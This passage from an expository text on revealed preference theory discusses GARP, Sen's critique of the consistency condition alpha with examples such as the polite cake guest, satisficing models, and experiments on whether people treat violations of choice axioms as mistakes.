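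To prove that strong congruence yields an ordering, let x W y mean that a chain of V's leads from x to y. W is transitive, but it may leave some options uncompared. A theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 lets us extend W to a complete ordering without overturning any strict preference. This ordering matches the observed choices. If x is among the choices from a menu, then x V y for every other option y on that menu, so the ordering ranks x at least as high as y. If the chooser rejected x and took w, then w V x. No chain can lead back from x to w, since congruence would then have put x among the choices. So w is strictly better than x under W, and therefore also in the completed ordering.

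When we observe choices on only some menus, many rankings may fit them. On a full domain the ordering is unique, but if we know only that someone takes x from the menu xy, the third option z could be above both, tied with x, between them, tied with y or below both. These are five of the 13 possible rankings of three options.

Economists often want the ordering to be convex as well, meaning that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, show that Richter's condition guarantees a convex ordering if, for each menu, the set of chosen bundles and the set of bundles outside the menu are both convex. Ordinary budgets meet the second requirement because a mixture of two unaffordable bundles is also unaffordable.

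Richter's theorem needs the full set C(S) for each menu, but a receipt shows only one purchase, and a shopper who was indifferent among all bundles could have produced any record of single purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat avoided this problem in 1967 by assuming that near any bundle there is a slightly better one. Passing over a strictly cheaper bundle then reveals a strict preference, because the shopper could have afforded something better than the cheaper bundle. The resulting condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), says that if a chain of V's leads from x to y, the shopper never buys y when x is strictly cheaper. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase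 one of the best the shopper could afford. Standard linear programming can check whether a record satisfies GARP. The fruit purchases violate it, since each bundle that the shopper passed over for the next one in the cycle cost $3 out of a $6 budget.

### Which menus should the axioms cover?

A condition on two menus at a time is enough to guarantee an ordering when we observe choices from every menu, but we need conditions on chains of choices if we observe only some. Economists have disagreed about which setting is right.

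Besides simplicity, Arrow gave a second reason for covering all finite menus, which he borrowed from Georgescu-Roegen. He argued that WARP seems reasonable because of how we think about choosing between two things, not because of the shape of a budget set. Arrow conceded that this approach skips some interesting mathematics but didn't consider that a strong objection.

Even with two goods there are infinitely many budgets, and we will observe choices from only a few. Sen argued in 1971 that anyone who applies WARP to all budgets is therefore already assuming more than they have seen. He questioned why the axiom should then be limited to budgets, since he saw no reason to expect people to choose consistently from budgets but not from other menus.

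In what he called the narrow version of the theory, Samuelson instead aimed to find everything that consistency implies about a finite set of observed prices and purchases. Richter's theorem applies to records of this kind. Hal Varian, whose 1982 paper popularized Afriat's test, wanted to check such data directly for consistency with preference maximization and then use them to predict purchases at other prices. Border points out that a theorem requiring a choice from every finite menu is useless for this purpose. Arrow and Sen were partly interested in how groups should decide, and a committee can judge whether a consistency condition is reasonable by asking what it would choose from menus it will never face.

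In lecture notes from 2008, Isaac suggests that the answer depends on what kind of claim WARP is. If it is a requirement of rationality, it should apply to every menu. If it is a hypothesis about behavior, limiting its scope is easier to defend, but then the natural limit is the set of choices we have observed, not the set of all budgets. This seems right, and it makes the traditional domain, which contains all budgets and nothing else, the hardest of the three to defend.

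Both approaches can detect the conflict in the choices of the shopper with three pairs. Arrow and Sen can ask what the shopper would take from xyz, and any answer breaks α. Varian can't ask this, but a condition on chains finds the same conflict in the three choices already made. This works only if the record contains the whole cycle, and real data may not. Isaac, drawing on the economist Robert Pollak, notes that a violation of SARP that doesn't also break WARP may take a very large number of observations to detect. If a household's spending grows much faster than prices change, its budgets may not cross. Each year it can afford everything it could afford the year before, and its new purchases were previously out of reach. Such a household can pass all these tests whatever it buys.

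## A guest who never takes the largest slice: choices that break α

A guest at a party wants as much cake as possible but thinks it greedy to take the largest slice on the plate, so the guest always takes the second-largest.

| Slices on the plate | What the guest takes |
|---|---|
| small, medium | small |
| small, large | small |
| medium, large | medium |
| small, medium, large | medium |

The guest takes the medium slice when all three are there but rejects it once the large one is gone, which breaks α. γ also fails, because the guest takes the small slice when it is offered with either of the others alone, but not when all three are there. β holds only because the guest always takes exactly one slice, so ties never arise.

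The guest's choices from pairs are misleading. They fit a ranking that puts the smallest slice first, as if the guest wanted as little cake as possible.

The shawarma customer's choices had the same pattern, with vegetarian, chicken and lamb in place of the small, medium and large slices. Yet the customer seems confused and the guest doesn't, because we know why the guest chooses this way.

### Other reasons to break α

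A chooser can also learn something from a longer menu. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who is offered fish or steak and orders fish. The waiter then says there are also frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. In the diner's experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and the diner trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak. This breaks α, because the diner chooses steak from the longer menu but not from the shorter one.

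Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the diner from people like the guest. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu. The menu is only evidence of that quality. The guest wants to avoid the largest slice *available*, and we can't describe that aim without referring to the menu.

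Luce and Raiffa also gave an example like the guest's, about the bargaining problems for which Nash first used a version of α. Suppose two people can split ten points of benefit in any way, and an arbitrator gives them five each. If every split that gives the first person more than five then becomes impossible, α requires the arbitrator to keep the even split. But five is now the most the first person could get, while the second could still get ten. An arbitrator who thinks both sides should give something up might instead give the first person four and the second six.

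Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, objects that some of these examples depend on the order in which people see the menus. In one of them, from Sen, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but would stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. If the acquaintance first offered cocaine and then withdrew it, the person would still stay home, and the choices would satisfy α. Similarly, a restaurant that has just run out of frog's legs is still a good restaurant. A choice function cannot represent such effects of order.

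This is a good objection if the record lists one person's successive choices. It is weaker if C(S) is what the diner *would* order if S were the only menu they ever saw, and we have to read most of a full domain that way. The diner then orders fish from the short menu and steak from the long one, so α fails again.

### Sen's argument

Sen, who had named α and proved theorems about it, argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that the idea of judging consistency from choices alone is "essentially confused". He held that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

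The guest's choices break α, but they no longer seem irrational once we know that the guest cares about manners as well as cake. So whether α is a reasonable demand on these choices depends on a fact about the guest that isn't in the table.

Brandt and Harrenstein take a similar view of their own example, a person who picks apple pie over brownies but brownies when chocolate mousse is also available. These choices might make us doubt the person's rationality, but they could equally reflect something about the situation that we haven't noticed.

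Baccelli separates two claims in Sen's argument. The first is that every consistency condition has reasonable exceptions, and the second is that we can defend such a condition only by assuming something about the chooser's preferences. Baccelli doubts the first claim but thinks that a close look at the examples strengthens the second. The second could be true even if the first is false, because a condition such as α might hold without exception once we make the right assumptions about preferences.

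### When do two options count as the same?

The main reply to Sen is that the guest's choices don't break α if we describe the options differently. Taking a medium slice is greedy when it is the largest on the plate, but not when there is a larger one beside it. If we count these as different options, the guest never rejects an option that they would take from a larger menu.

| Slices on the plate | What the guest takes |
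|---|---|
| small, medium (largest) | small |
| small, large (largest) | small |
| medium, large (largest) | medium |
| small, medium, large (largest) | medium |

α now holds. The first menu is no longer part of the last, because the last doesn't contain a medium slice that is the largest on the plate. A ranking also fits the choices: medium first, then small, then any slice that is the largest on its plate.

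We can do this without writing the norm into the option, because "largest on the plate" is an ordinary fact about a slice, and the guest has to know it to follow the rule. But the new domain is not full, since nobody can offer just a small and a medium slice with neither being the largest. α and β therefore no longer guarantee a ranking in general.

The same method can make any choices satisfy α. Suppose we describe every option by its whole menu, so that "chicken from a menu with lamb" and "chicken from a menu without lamb" are always different options. Then no option appears on two menus, so no menu contains another and α forbids nothing. The shawarma customer counts as consistent, and so does someone who chooses by rolling dice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the conditions are uninteresting if violating them is logically impossible.

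The reply therefore needs a rule for when options count as the same. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose sorting the menus that contain an option x into groups. Two menus belong in the same group if taking x from one is no different, as far as the chooser's aims are concerned, from taking x from the other. The new option is x together with the group its menu belongs to. The guest's medium slice needs two groups, one for menus where it is the largest slice and one for menus with a larger slice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that this redescription never creates a violation of α, WARP or congruence, though it can remove one.

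The groups depend on the facts of the choice, not on how bad it is. Taking the only pear from a fruit tray is a different choice from taking a pear after the hostess has said that the apples come from her own trees, even though the two may be equally rude.

Baccelli redescribes another of Sen's cases by changing what the person is choosing between. Someone fasts when there is plenty of food but eats when there is only a little, because fasting is meaningful only if one could have eaten well. This breaks α if the options are meals. Baccelli suggests that this person really cares about having the larger menu. They would choose the menu with plenty of food over the smaller one, and their choices between menus would satisfy α.

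### Building the norm into the choice rule

Other economists keep the original options and change the rule for choosing among them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss a model by Bossert and Suzumura in which a norm forbids some options on each menu and the chooser takes the best of the rest. For the guest, the norm forbids the largest slice, and the ranking puts bigger slices first. This ranking matches what the guest wants, unlike the reverse ranking suggested by the guest's choices from pairs.

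The model assumes that people never break the norm. But someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango on the tray, even though they would politely leave the last pear. The model also fits the arbitrator badly, because no split is forbidden. The arbitrator weighs one person's disappointment against the other's.

Baigent and Gaertner's 1996 model is closer to the guest's own rule. The chooser takes the best options if several tie, but takes the next best if there is a single best option. So if two slices tie for largest, the guest can take either one. This model describes the guest well, but not the diner.

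Bossert and Suzumura thought their model made the theory of rationalizable choice compatible with Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that neither that model nor their own does so. A theorist has to know what the chooser cares about before writing down the norm or sorting the menus into groups, which was Sen's point. When someone breaks α, either their choices are incoherent or we have described their options wrongly, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

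This is hard to dispute, given that the guest and the shawarma customer have the same table of choices. But α is still useful once we know someone's aims. If the customer tells us that they care only about how the dish tastes, and that the lamb tells them nothing about the chicken, then they have no reason to switch. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen answers yes to the title's question but says there are still practical reasons to use the conditions.

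### Dropping α but keeping γ

Someone can also break α without following a norm or learning from the menu. Suppose x is slightly better than y, and both are much better than z.

| Menu | What the person may choose |
|---|---|
| xy | x |
| xz | x |
| yz | y |
| xyz | x, y |

With only x and y to compare, the person notices that x is better. When z is added, they have more to keep track of and notice only that z is worse than the other two. The coffee drinker, by contrast, can't taste small differences on any menu.

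α fails because y is among the choices from xyz but not from xy. γ holds because x is the only option that wins both of its pairs, and it is among the choices from all three. Of the 189 choice functions on three options, 93 satisfy γ, and 68 of those break α.

In *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, Tyson (2005) models a person whose perceived preferences can vary with the menu, and who chooses whatever they don't perceive as worse than something else on it. The only restriction is that if they perceive a preference between two options on a large menu, they also perceive it on any smaller menu containing both. So adding options can hide a preference but can't reveal one. Tyson shows that, on a full domain, choices satisfy γ if and only if they come from perceived preferences of this kind.

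To see why such choices satisfy γ, suppose x is chosen from both S and T but not from S ∪ T. Then the person perceives some option y as better than x on S ∪ T. Since y is in S or in T, they must perceive that preference on that smaller menu too, so x couldn't have been chosen from it.

For the converse, we have to construct the perceived preferences from choices that satisfy γ. We say that y is perceived as better than x on a menu B if x is never chosen from a menu within B that contains both. If y is perceived as better than x on B, it is then also perceived as better on every smaller menu within B that contains both.

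- If x is among the choices from B, nothing on B is perceived as better than x, because B itself is a menu that contains both options and from which x may be chosen.
- If nothing on B is perceived as better than x, then for each y in B there is some menu within B that contains y and has x among its choices. Together these menus make up B, so by γ x is among the choices from B.

α corresponds to the opposite restriction, that a preference perceived on a small menu is also perceived on larger ones. If both restrictions hold, the menu makes no difference to which preferences the person perceives, and we are back to Sen's theorem that α and γ yield a single relation.

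The choices in the table also satisfy the stronger version of β, which requires C(S) ⊆ C(T) whenever S ∩ C(T) is nonempty. Tyson shows that the perceived preferences then form a ranking on each menu, which may get coarser as the menu grows. If the choices from pairs also contain no cycles, the person chooses as if every option had a fixed score and every menu had a pass mark. For example, x, y and z could score 3, 2 and 1, with a pass mark of 3 for xy and 2 for xyz. This is a version of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or taking an option that is good enough without checking that it is the best.

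A larger menu doesn't always make preferences harder to see. The diner learns that steak is the better order *because* the menu gets longer. If the diner would also choose fish over frog's legs and over snails, then fish is chosen from every pair that includes it but not from the full menu, which violates γ. Tyson's model therefore suits people who have trouble comparing many options, but not people who use the menu as evidence.

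### Do people regard violations as mistakes?

Showing people their violations of α and letting them revise their choices is one way to tell the guest from someone who made a mistake. The guest would see no reason to change, but someone who took y from xyz because they missed a small difference would probably want to switch to x.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They tested six axioms. One, which they call independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if you choose a lottery from a menu of three, you also choose it when it is paired with either of the other two. This is α restricted to menus of three and two, for people who choose exactly one option.

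The experiment had three stages.

1. Participants decided whether they wanted the axiom to choose for them. If they did, and this decision was the one that counted for payment, they picked a lottery from three and the axiom then picked the same one from two. Otherwise they made the second choice themselves. Participants also considered the opposite rule, which always picks the other lottery from the pair.
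2. They chose between actual lotteries, in questions that the researchers had selected to produce violations. For example, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a 20% chance of $7 was also available, but take the 40% chance of $6 when it wasn't.
3. They saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

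Most participants (83%) endorsed the axiom, and only 12% endorsed its opposite. But 38% of those who endorsed it later violated it at least once. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 78% of these 63 violations, dropped the axiom in 2% and changed neither in 19%.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, repeated the test of this axiom online with 451 people in the United States, after registering their analysis plan. They changed some lotteries to make each violation easier to interpret. They also reanalyzed the original data, averaging the share of violations that each person revised so that people with many violations didn't count for more.

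| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Bayle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 451 |
| Endorsed the axiom | 83% | 78% |
| Endorsed its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Rate of violations among those who endorsed the axiom | about 17% | 18% |
| Average share of violations revised to fit the axiom | 71% | 21% |
| Average share of violations revised to fit the opposite rule | 17% | 7% |

In the replication, people who hadn't endorsed the axiom violated it about as often as those who had (19% compared with 18%). Bayle and colleagues conclude that people do see violations of this axiom as mistakes, because participants revised toward it significantly more often than toward its opposite.

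The replication gives much weaker support for this than the original. On average, people revised only about a fifth of their violations to fit the axiom. At least 29% of participants must have endorsed both the axiom and its opposite, which suggests that many weren't paying attention or didn't understand the rules. Inattention could also explain the low revision rate. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people leave conflicts alone because revising takes effort, so an unrevised violation may not be deliberate.

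Neither experiment tests Sen's examples. The participants knew the odds and prizes of each lottery, so they learned nothing about two lotteries from the addition of a third, and taking the best one wasn't rude. A person could sensibly endorse the axiom for lotteries and still leave the largest slice of cake for someone else.
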